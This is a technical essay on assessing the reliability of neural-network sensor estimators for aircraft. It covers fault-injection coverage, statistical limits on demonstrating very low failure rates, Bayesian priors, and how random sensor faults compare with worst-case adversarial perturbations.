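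Yet the team saw no fault escape detection in the experiments behind these figures. Both coverages are lower limits that depend on the number of injections, so a longer campaign with equally good results would have lowered the calculated failure rate without any change to the computer.

### The rule of three

If an estimator survives each fault with probability C, it survives n independent faults in a row with probability Cⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any C for which Cⁿ is less than 0.05. Setting Cⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln C, and the first volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives the same formula for any confidence level. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln C is close to −(1 − C) when C is near 1:

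n ≈ 3/(1 − C)

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, 1 − C is at most about 3/n. The Virginia team's figure of 99.95 per cent came from 6,159 detected faults in the reactor-protection software, for which 3/n is 0.049 per cent.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite the best-known target for civil airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They calculate that if a system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an airliner has many critical systems.

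For a sensor that develops a fault 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the target requires 1 − C to be at most 10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 independent injections without a failure. If one injection causes a failure, the upper limit on 1 − C rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 injections in total.

In one part of the reactor campaign, 200 injections took about 17 hours. At that pace, 300,000 injections would take almost three years. Simulation makes that many manageable for a neural estimator. At one minute per run, they would take 5,000 hours on one computer running in real time, or about two days on 100.

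### What the calculation takes for granted

Those 300,000 runs support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ only if engineers know how often sensors develop faults, the injected faults resemble real ones, the test conditions match those in use, and faults occur one at a time. A learned estimator can cause problems with each of these assumptions.

**Fault rates.** The failure rate is proportional to λ, so a tenfold error in λ causes a tenfold error in the failure rate. Repair records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. A crew may never notice a slow drift in one accelerometer, but a network uses the drifting value in every estimate. If mechanics find only one drift in three, the true rate for the drifts in the table is 3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, and the total failure rate rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

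Engineers can reply that sensor fault rates are much easier to measure than estimator failure rates. The rule of three also applies to operating time, so 30,000 sensor-hours without a fault support a fault rate λ of at most 10⁻⁴ per hour. A hundred aircraft could collect those hours in 300 hours each, if someone checks the recordings for drifts and freezes as well as dead sensors.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. In their hypothetical log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A coarser log would record four failures without their type, so all four could have been missed hazards. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such data can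 produce dangerously optimistic claims. A flight log has a similar gap if it records that the autopilot switched to a backup but not whether the estimate was wrong.

**Representative faults.** When testers draw faults evenly from a list, measured coverage is too low if the system handles common faults better than rare ones, and too high if it handles them worse. Too low is the safer mistake. The Virginia team expects systems to handle common faults better, because designers concentrate on the faults they see most often, but it found no study that had checked this. The expectation is weaker for a neural network. If engineers add random noise to its training data but no frozen signals, the network may cope well with noise and badly with freezes, whichever is more common in service. Weighting the results afterwards can correct the proportions of the faults, but it can't correct for simulated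 faults that don't resemble real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no method for testing in one environment and predicting reliability in another. With neural networks, engineers may also not know which differences between environments matter. For example, an airline that starts flying to a mountain airport might expose an estimator to combinations of altitude and turbulence that were absent from its training data. Reweighting coverage by phase of flight helps only with phases that the tests included.

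A second fault may arrive while an estimator is still handling the first. Arlat and colleagues approximate the effect on coverage by C* ≈ C − λ*·T, where C is the coverage for single faults, λ* is the rate at which further faults arrive and T is the average time taken to handle a fault. With nine sensors that each develop 10⁻⁴ faults an hour, the other eight give λ* = 8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. If handling takes two seconds, coverage falls by less than one part in a million. If a drift goes unnoticed for ten hours, coverage falls by 0.8 percentage points, from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent, and the failure rate is 2.6 times as high.

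The formula still treats the faults as unrelated. Engineers handle a common cause of several faults, such as an overheated equipment bay, by making it a separate class with its own rate and injections. If the bay overheats once in a million hours and the estimator fails every time, that adds 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, twice the total from all the single faults in the table.

Taking the median estimate from several networks offers less protection than it appears to. If they all read the same frozen accelerometer, they may all be wrong together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs. Versions failed together on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and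 Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Networks trained on the same flights are likely to estimate poorly during the same manoeuvres.

**Retraining.** Even if all these conditions hold, the result applies only to the network that the engineers tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it might do. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so it's a larger change than most repairs. Engineers can rerun an automated campaign on the retrained network in days, but they can't do the same with the months of flying that gave them confidence in the old one.

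### Failures with healthy sensors

The sum also leaves out failures that happen while every sensor is working. A network may give a wrong angle because the manoeuvre was missing from its training data or because it learned the relation between sensors and angle poorly. If λ₀ is the rate of such failures, the total failure rate becomes λ₀ + Σ λᵢ(1 − Cᵢ).

For a learned estimator, λ₀ could easily be the larger part. Fault-free golden runs provide little evidence about it. A thousand one-hour runs without a failure show only that λ₀ is below about 3 × 10⁻³ an hour. That limit is 6,000 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the sensor faults, so improving coverage further would make little difference to the failure rate the engineer could claim for the whole estimator.

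Under Butler and Finelli's model of software failure, an estimator that runs 50 times a second and fails independently at each step can fail only once in about 180 trillion estimates to meet a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Real estimation errors come in clusters because successive readings are similar, so there are far fewer separate situations in which the estimator may fail, but the allowed hourly rate stays the same.

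### Why direct testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Directly demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would occur after about 114 years on average.

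Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the test enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early and each later repair removes a rarer one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement seen in six programs and calculated that finding the last bug necessary to reach their target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern at a modest level of reliability in a command and control system, where the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

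Littlewood and Strigini also treat the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an assessor who starts with almost no information, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99 per cent chance of surviving another ten hours but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000. To be 50 per cent sure that it will survive a billion hours, the assessor would have to observe a billion hours without a failure. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability reduces the hours needed, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief, which the assessor has to justify with other evidence.

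Fault injection avoids part of this limit. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability in 16 days for a system that received one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second. Sensor faults, however, are rare enough for the same approach to work. At 10⁻⁴ faults an hour, 300,000 faults would take three billion hours to occur naturally, as long as the direct test. Injecting them takes 5,000 simulated hours. Injection saves this time by splitting the failure rate into λ and 1 − C, so engineers still have to establish λ and the realism of the faults by other means. It doesn't shorten the testing needed for λ₀, because a healthy estimator has no rare fault to inject.

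Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main limit then becomes doubt about the test equipment and about the method for judging whether an answer is correct. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a simulator models freezes wrongly, and in that case the estimator would really fail on one freeze in 1,000, this possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ to the expected value of 1 − C. That amount is the whole allowance for the 10⁻⁹ target, and more runs on the same simulator would not reduce it.

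Engineers disagree about what to do with these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that *IEC 61508*, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults and want better engineering practices instead. Others defend certifying aircraft software without a number by arguing that 10⁻⁹ is impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between practices still requires judging which one makes accidents less likely, and that this is a question about probability. They also deny having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence.

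### Operational profiles and prior beliefs for learned components

Dong, Huang and colleagues adapt these methods to machine learning in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), extending a model from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). They estimate the probability that a classifier, a network that assigns its inputs to categories, gets a random input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, then estimate how often real use falls into each cell and what share of the inputs in that cell the network gets wrong. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding the results gives the overall probability. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases.

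For an estimator, "wrong" would mean an estimation error above the tolerance, and the result would be evidence about λ₀. The method would be less suitable for sensor faults, because recordings of healthy flights contain hardly any frozen or drifting signals, and a profile based on them would give those cells almost no weight. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of nine inputs into ten ranges produces a billion cells, and a network that reads 64 successive values from each sensor has far more. Any practical version has to group similar inputs and assume that the network treats them alike.

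The profile is often a guess. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) discusses a language model that scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If 80 per cent of a user's tasks resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the user would see about 84 per cent correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the same model would give about 62 per cent correct answers.

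One remedy is to carry the uncertainty about the profile into the final figure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language-model agents by giving the share of each type of task as a range, which narrows as the usage log grows. A standard formula puts the share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where m of the M logged cases are of the given type and s, often set to 2, controls how cautious the range is. The estimator in the earlier example survives 95 per cent of faults in cruise and 60 per cent in turns. If one of five randomly sampled moments of flight is a turn, turns could make up 14 to 43 per cent of flying time, and coverage lies between 80 and 90 per cent. With 100 turns among 500 moments, it lies between 87.9 and 88.0 per cent.

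*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that common "neutral" priors can give dangerously optimistic results when testers have seen few or no failures, because these priors add unjustified assumptions. It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

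For example, an engineer may be 90 per cent confident, before any injections, that an estimator mishandles no more than one fault in a million. She wants to claim no more than one in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is exactly one in a million and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one in 100,000. After n injections without a failure, her confidence in the claim is at least:

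0.9·e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.9·e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1·e^(−n/100,000))

This comes to 95.7 per cent after 100,000 injections and 99.3 per cent after 300,000. The prior belief cuts the number of runs needed for 95 per cent confidence to less than a third. But few engineers could justify 90 per cent prior confidence in a one-in-a-million figure for a neural network.

The calculation also assumes independent trials and an unchanging operational profile, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* calls changes of profile a major challenge. Salako and Muhammad describe two lines of work on related problems. The first is to reuse evidence from before a software change for the new version, if the assessor can justify some confidence that the change was an improvement. That could spare engineers from starting again after every retraining, although they would have to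 show that the new network is no worse on the faults that matter. The second is to release vehicles in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low and each period of safe operation supports a wider release.

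## How random faults differ from worst-case perturbations

The failure rates in the previous calculations depend on how often each fault occurs, but adversarial testing does not take frequency into account. The tester sets a limit on how far the readings may change and searches within that limit for the change that makes the estimate most wrong. Most research on adversarial testing concerns image classifiers, but *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) defines it for models that output a number, as an estimator does.

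### Searching for the worst input within a limit

For an estimator f with readings x and a true value y, the tester looks for:

max |f(x + δ) − y| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The adversarial perturbation δ is a list with one change for each input, and ε is the perturbation budget. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole list. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the size of the largest single change. Sensors have different units, so the examples below measure each change in standard deviations of that sensor's readings.

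If the autopilot tolerates an estimation error of up to τ, fault injection estimates the probability that a fault in service will push the error past τ. An adversarial test checks whether any perturbation within the budget can do so. One such perturbation is enough to show that the estimator can fail within the budget, but one harmful fault hardly changes the estimated probability if thousands of others did no harm.

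A linear estimator, f(x) = w·x + b, computes a weighted sum of its sensor readings plus a constant. Suppose it has nine inputs, each with a weight of 0.5° per standard deviation, and its estimate is 0.1° too high when all the sensors are healthy. If each reading may change by up to 0.4 standard deviations, the worst perturbation raises all nine by 0.4. The estimation error is then 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9°, just inside a tolerance of 2°.

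Ribeiro and Schön prove that a linear model's worst-case error equals the size of its existing estimation error plus ε times a norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values if the budget limits the perturbation's maximum norm, and the weights' Euclidean norm if it limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm. Hölder's inequality shows that no perturbation within the budget can cause a larger error. Under the maximum norm, a tester can reach this limit by moving each reading by ε in the direction of its weight's sign.

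Neural networks have no such simple formula, so testers usually search for the worst case with projected gradient descent, the method associated with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The tester starts with a perturbation within the allowed limit and calculates how a small change in each reading would affect the estimation error. The tester then moves every reading slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any reading that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats the process.

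In the nine-input example, a search that starts from the healthy readings and takes steps of 0.1 reaches the worst case in four steps. If it starts from readings that make the estimate too low, it lowers all nine by 0.4 and stops at an estimation error of 1.7°. Testers start from several points to reduce the risk of missing the worst case. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues restarted their search ten times for each small colour image.

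Even with restarts, the search may miss a larger estimation error. If preprocessing rounds the readings, for instance, most tiny changes have no effect, so the calculation gives no direction to move in. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) examined several published defences for image networks that had seemed to work only because they disabled the search in a similar way. None of them improved accuracy in random noise, so a noise test would have been an easy way to expose the problem.

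A certified bound instead gives an upper limit on the worst case. Software takes each input's possible range, carries it through the network layer by layer, and calculates a range that must contain the output. This range can be much wider than necessary. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons each pass it on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If the last layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, the result is always zero, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Ford and colleagues note that finding the exact answer means solving an NP-hard problem for every test input, which can take impractically long. For a large network, the tester may therefore know only that the worst case lies between the result of the search and the certified bound.

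Both figures depend on the situation. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses network verification to bound the error of a system that estimates its position from landmarks. For the same limit on measurement changes, the error can be larger where the landmarks give poor information about position, so the system's safety filter acts more cautiously there. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) analyses a network that predicts future values from a sequence of past ones. If the network's internal dynamics are unstable, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, although the true worst case may be smaller.

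### Why a random direction does less harm

The gap between typical and worst-case harm is easiest to calculate for a linear estimator with weights w and a perturbation δ whose Euclidean norm is at most ε. The perturbation changes the estimate by w·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this change to ε‖w‖. The change reaches this limit when δ has norm ε and points in the same direction as w.

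Now let δ = εu, where u is a direction of length 1 chosen at random in d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to 1 and no component is special, so each square averages 1/d. Products of two different components average zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The mean square of w·u is therefore ‖w‖²/d, and the typical (root-mean-square) change in the estimate is:

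ε‖w‖/√d

For a perturbation of a given length, the worst-case change in the estimate is √d times the typical change, where d is the number of inputs. The example has nine inputs, so the factor is 3. There, ‖w‖ is 0.5° × √9 = 1.5°, and a perturbation of length 1 changes the estimate by 1.5° at worst and typically by 0.5°. An estimator that reads 64 successive values from each of nine sensors has 576 inputs and a factor of 24. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs and a factor of about 388.

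These factors largely determine whether random testing can come close to the worst case. With nine inputs, about 14 per cent of random directions produce more than half the worst-case change. About one in 2,600 produces more than 90 per cent of it, so a campaign of 10,000 random perturbations would probably include a few that do. For the image, half the worst case is 194 times the typical change, and no computer could run enough random trials to have a realistic chance of reaching it.

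### When real faults line up with the worst case

Sensor faults do not usually shift readings in random directions. The worst perturbation under the maximum norm raised every reading by 0.4 standard deviations, and an overheated equipment bay could do the same if the heat shifted all nine readings by an equal number of standard deviations. The estimate would then rise by 1.8°. If each reading instead moved up or down by 0.4 standard deviations at random, the estimate would typically change by 0.6°.

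The harm from a shared bias depends on the signs of the weights. If five of the nine weights were +0.5° and four were −0.5°, the same bias would change the estimate by only 0.2°. An attacker could still change it by 1.8° by raising some readings and lowering others. Common causes therefore do less harm to an estimator that works with differences between sensors than to one that averages many similar sensors.

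Ribeiro and Schön describe a model whose typical estimation error shrinks towards zero as it gains inputs, while the largest error possible when each input can shift by up to a fixed amount grows without limit. In a version with 100 inputs, each input carries a tenth of the quantity of interest, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model multiplies each input by 0.1 and adds up the results, which gives a typical estimation error of 0.1. But if every input reads 0.1 too high, which is one standard deviation of its noise, the estimate is too high by 1, the standard deviation of the quantity.

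Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, calculated how correlation between inputs affects the gap. They asked how much larger random noise must be than the smallest harmful perturbation before it is likely to change a linear classifier's answer. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio is roughly:

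‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, the ratio of worst-case output error to the error from a random fault is √d, where d is the number of inputs. The ratio falls to about 1 if a single cause moves all the inputs in proportion to their weights.

If a fault of size ε hits one sensor at random, the typical change in the estimate is again ε‖w‖/√d, but extreme changes may be much more common than with random noise on all the sensors. Suppose one sensor has a weight of 1.5° and the other eight have no effect. One fault in nine then produces the largest change possible for a fault of that size, while only about one in 2,600 perturbations in a random direction across all nine inputs comes within 10 per cent of it. A few dozen injected faults would probably reveal the estimator's dependence on that sensor, but a short test with random noise on all nine inputs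 could easily understate it.

### From linear models to neural networks

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, described a gap between random and adversarial perturbations for simple classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the theory to neural networks. A perturbation harms a classifier when it moves the input across the boundary between two classes. An estimator's comparable boundaries are the inputs at which its error equals the tolerance.

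Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues restrict the adversary to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. They prove that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, the shortest harmful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times r, with high probability. The factor falls from √d when m = 1, where the adversary can choose only how far to go along one random line, to 1 when m = d, where the adversary is unrestricted. When m is 1 per cent of d, the factor is 10, so even a small amount of almost entirely random noise can do harm if an adversary controls a little of it.

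The theorem's bounds are much looser when m is small. At the confidence setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the bounds are within about 15 per cent of √(d/m) once m reaches 250. For a single random direction (m = 1), they range from about 0.3√d to 33√d.

A neural network's boundary can curve, so their second theorem requires it to be nearly flat. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches it there and fits on either side. R is the smallest radius of any such ball, and the boundary's curvature κ is 1/R. The theorem requires κ·r to be at most 0.2·m/d, divided by a constant that is close to 1 for large m. The factor then lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), ignoring the constants from the linear theorem. If m is 1 per cent of d, R must be at least about 500 times r.

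Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature reliably in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries between pairs of classes looked nearly flat. They also tested the prediction on four image networks. On average, the shortest harmful perturbations they found were 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted, for values of m down to 1 per cent of d. This is good evidence for image networks, but the theorem assumes a smooth boundary. If an estimator switches to a backup source when a reading passes a threshold, its output may jump at that threshold.

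Ford and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the share of noisy inputs that fail to the distance of the nearest failure. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ affects every input, and a share μ of the noisy inputs cause failures. If the failures fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, only the noise perpendicular to that boundary matters. That part of the noise has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are, so the distance from the healthy input to the nearest failure is:

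D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1 per cent it gives −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest failure is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise, σ√d, does depend on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Typical length of noise | Nearest failure if 1% of noisy inputs fail | Nearest failure if one in a million fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
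| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

For the image, the smallest perturbation that causes a failure is far smaller than the typical noise, whether 1 per cent of noisy inputs fail or only one in a million. With nine inputs, it is slightly smaller than the typical noise if 1 per cent fail, but larger if only one in a million does. An estimator can fail by being too high or too low, so the tester should apply the formula to each kind of failure separately.

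Most of the image networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the half-space prediction. In one example, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The half-space formula predicts that the nearest input with that label is 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A low count for one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

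The same formula gives a strict upper limit if the tester measures distances from the noisy inputs instead of the healthy one. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of less than one half fails, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. This holds for a failure region of any shape, and a half-space keeps failures furthest away. If 1 per cent of noisy inputs fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of them are within about 0.23 of a failure.

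A network that passes tests with random noise may still fail under a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found small harmful perturbations for 94.2 per cent of the images they tested on ResNet50, a widely used image network. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the smallest attack they had found. At least one of these changed the label for only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images. They also prove that, near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random perturbation causes a failure falls exponentially as the number of values in each input grows.

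In simpler tests on images with 3,072 inputs, random perturbations up to twice as long as the adversarial one changed the label of 0.17 per cent of vulnerable images, and those up to ten times as long changed the label of about 41 per cent. If the decision boundary had been perfectly flat and at the distance of the attack, even the longer perturbations would have changed the label of almost no images. The boundaries must have been curved or closer than the attack distance, so √d, where d is the number of inputs, is only a rough guide to the results of random tests.

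### From a safe budget to safe faults

In the nine-input example, the estimation error stays below 2° for every perturbation of up to 0.4 standard deviations per reading. An engineer can conclude from this that the estimator is safe when sensors fail only if three conditions hold: 1.9° is the true worst case, the engineer has checked the situations in which faults will occur, and every fault keeps the readings within that limit. The formula guarantees the first condition for a linear estimator, and a certified bound below 2° would suffice for a network.

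Ordinary faults do not meet the third requirement. If one of the inputs is the earlier accelerometer, with a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.2 g, a zero output moves the reading by five standard deviations, more than 12 times the budget. The estimate falls by 2.5° and is then 2.4° too low. If the accelerometer instead freezes at 1 g before a turn that reaches 1.5 g, its reading is 2.5 standard deviations too low. The estimate falls by only 1.25° and the estimator survives, but the adversarial test gave no evidence that it would.

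Whether a fault lies within the budget can also depend on the norm. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations in one sensor is well within a maximum-norm budget of 0.4. But if the network reads 64 successive values from that sensor, these small errors together have a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, which exceeds a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

Raising ε to 5 would include the zero output, but it would also let all nine readings move by five standard deviations at once. The worst-case change would be 22.5°. Few useful estimators could pass such a test, because the perturbation could make level flight look like a steep turn. A tester could instead let one sensor at a time take any value within its physical range and keep the others within a small ε.

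If a certified bound covers input changes of up to 0.4 standard deviations in a given situation, the estimator will handle every fault within that limit, including faults that nobody has thought of. Fault injection can't guarantee this, because it tests only the faults that engineers know how to simulate. But in a closed loop, even a harmless estimation error can slightly alter the aircraft's path, so the bound also has to cover the situations that the aircraft reaches as a result.

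### From surviving faults to the absence of bad inputs

Surviving every random fault in a campaign does not prove that an estimator has no bad inputs. If one random fault in a million causes a failure, a campaign of 10,000 independent faults has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. With a million faults, the chance is still 37 per cent.

A failure that occurs in only one in a million sensor faults may be acceptable if it happens only by chance. If the sensor develops a fault 10⁻⁴ times an hour, this adds 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour, a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ target for airliners. But an attacker who has found the failure and can reproduce the readings that trigger it can cause it at will.

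Some bad inputs can never appear in a fault injection campaign. The nine-input estimator tolerates any bias of up to 3.8 standard deviations in a single sensor, so a campaign that injects one such bias per run would never record a failure. But a bias of only 0.43 standard deviations in all nine sensors at once raises the estimation error to just over 2°, and no number of single-sensor runs would expose this.

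The conclusion can be sound when the range of possible inputs is small. If the estimator always gives the same output for the same readings and the possible faults form a finite list, a tester can run them all. It also helps to know a limit on how much the estimate can change when a reading changes. Suppose the estimate never changes by more than 2° per standard deviation of one sensor's reading. Testing biases from −4 to 4 standard deviations in steps of 0.1 takes 81 runs for each situation, and no bias in between can change the estimate by more than 0.1° from the nearest tested one. If the largest tested estimation error is 1.8°, every bias in that range is safe in the situations tested, because the error can't exceed 1.9°. Covering all combinations of biases in nine sensors would take 81⁹ runs, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, for each situation.

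In a random fault test, a failure is more informative than a success. If a random fault within the perturbation budget makes the estimator fail, that shows without an adversarial search that the estimator isn't robust to every input within the budget. Ford and colleagues argue on similar grounds that image networks that still make mistakes in random noise can't be secure against attackers.

### The same readings from wear and from an attack

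A drift, like a freeze, can come from a broken sensor or from an intruder. A worn pressure sensor might drift upwards by a tenth of a standard deviation every minute. If an intruder adds the same drift to a healthy sensor's readings on an otherwise identical flight, the estimates and any alarms based on the readings will be the same. A tester who has already injected this drift to study wear doesn't need to repeat the run to study the attack.

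Wear and attack differ in how likely they are to produce that drift. In the coverage formula, C = Σ p(f, a)·y(f, a), they have the same outcomes y but different probabilities p. If the sensor could produce 1,000 patterns of drift, all equally likely under wear, and the estimator mishandles one of them, coverage under wear is 99.9 per cent. Coverage is zero against an attacker who knows the harmful pattern and can reproduce it. An attacker who picks a pattern blindly does no more harm than wear, so the attacker's knowledge and access matter as much as the intention.

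If engineers add a check that catches the harmful pattern, an attacker might switch to another, possibly one outside the original 1,000. A worn sensor will not change how it drifts to avoid the check. Fault-injection results therefore remain useful evidence about wear as long as the sensors and the network stay the same, but evidence about attacks can become outdated whenever an attacker learns something new.

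### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed several measures that give rare, harmful inputs more weight than an average does but do not depend only on the worst input. Suppose a campaign injects 1,000 equally likely faults, and the estimation error is 0.5° in 990 runs, 3° in nine and 10° in one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.53° |
| q-norm with q = 2 | 0.65° |
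| q-norm with q = 10 | 5.0° |
| q-norm with q = 100 | 9.3° |
| Level exceeded in at most 1% of runs | 0.5° |
| Level exceeded in at most 0.5% of runs | 3° |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | 3.7° |
| Largest | 10° |

Rice and colleagues proposed the q-norm as a scale for robustness. To calculate it, the tester raises each estimation error to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. When q = 1, the q-norm is the average error, and as q grows it approaches the largest error.

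The q-norm is hard to estimate by random sampling when q is high, because it depends on rare results. If the tester in this example runs 500 of the faults, chosen at random, there is an even chance of missing the one that causes 10°. Missing it would give an estimate of about 2.9° for q = 100, instead of 9.3°.

Rice and colleagues instead used path sampling, which starts with ordinary random perturbations and gradually favours more harmful ones. They measured harm by the loss of a standard image network, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The average loss under random perturbations was 0.453. For q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.216 and path sampling 4.991, while a direct search for the worst case gave 18.142. Both sampling methods tend to underestimate the true value for a given q, so the path sampling estimate was closer to it, but it was still far below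 the worst case.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) ignore a chosen share ρ of perturbations. Their measure is the smallest value that the loss exceeds for at most that share. With ρ = 1 per cent, the result in the example is 0.5°, because all ten serious failures fall within the ignored share. Halving ρ raises the result to 3°. Robey and colleagues train their networks with a stricter, related measure, the average loss over the worst share of perturbations, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk.

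One of their networks gave the correct label under at least 99 per cent of random perturbations for 88.55 per cent of test images, but it got only 0.71 per cent of images right when they searched for the worst perturbation of each. They also prove that, for a simple linear classifier with d inputs, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of perturbations shrinks roughly as 1/√d, whereas the loss from requiring robustness to all of them does not vanish. An estimator with nine inputs would benefit less from this than an image network.

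Researchers now call this general approach probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues with introducing it in 2018 and defines it as the probability that a random perturbation around a given input does not cause the classifier to make an error. Coverage is the same kind of quantity. It differs mainly in using freezes, drifts and other faults in the proportions expected in service, while studies of probabilistic robustness usually draw small changes from a simple mathematical distribution.

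The distribution from which random perturbations are drawn can change the result considerably. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image networks trained in different ways. One ordinary network kept the correct label for 97.64 per cent of small, uniformly distributed perturbations but for almost no images under attack. When the perturbations were four times as large, it kept the correct label for 47 per cent under uniform noise and about 30 per cent under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size. Zhang and colleagues also found that training against attacks usually improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, while training on random perturbations did little against strong attacks.

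Results can also depend on which inputs testers count. Zhang and colleagues include only images that a network labels correctly without noise, much as a fault-injection tester reports flights separately if their golden runs fail. They found that the code from Robey and colleagues also counted images that the network mislabeled without noise, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

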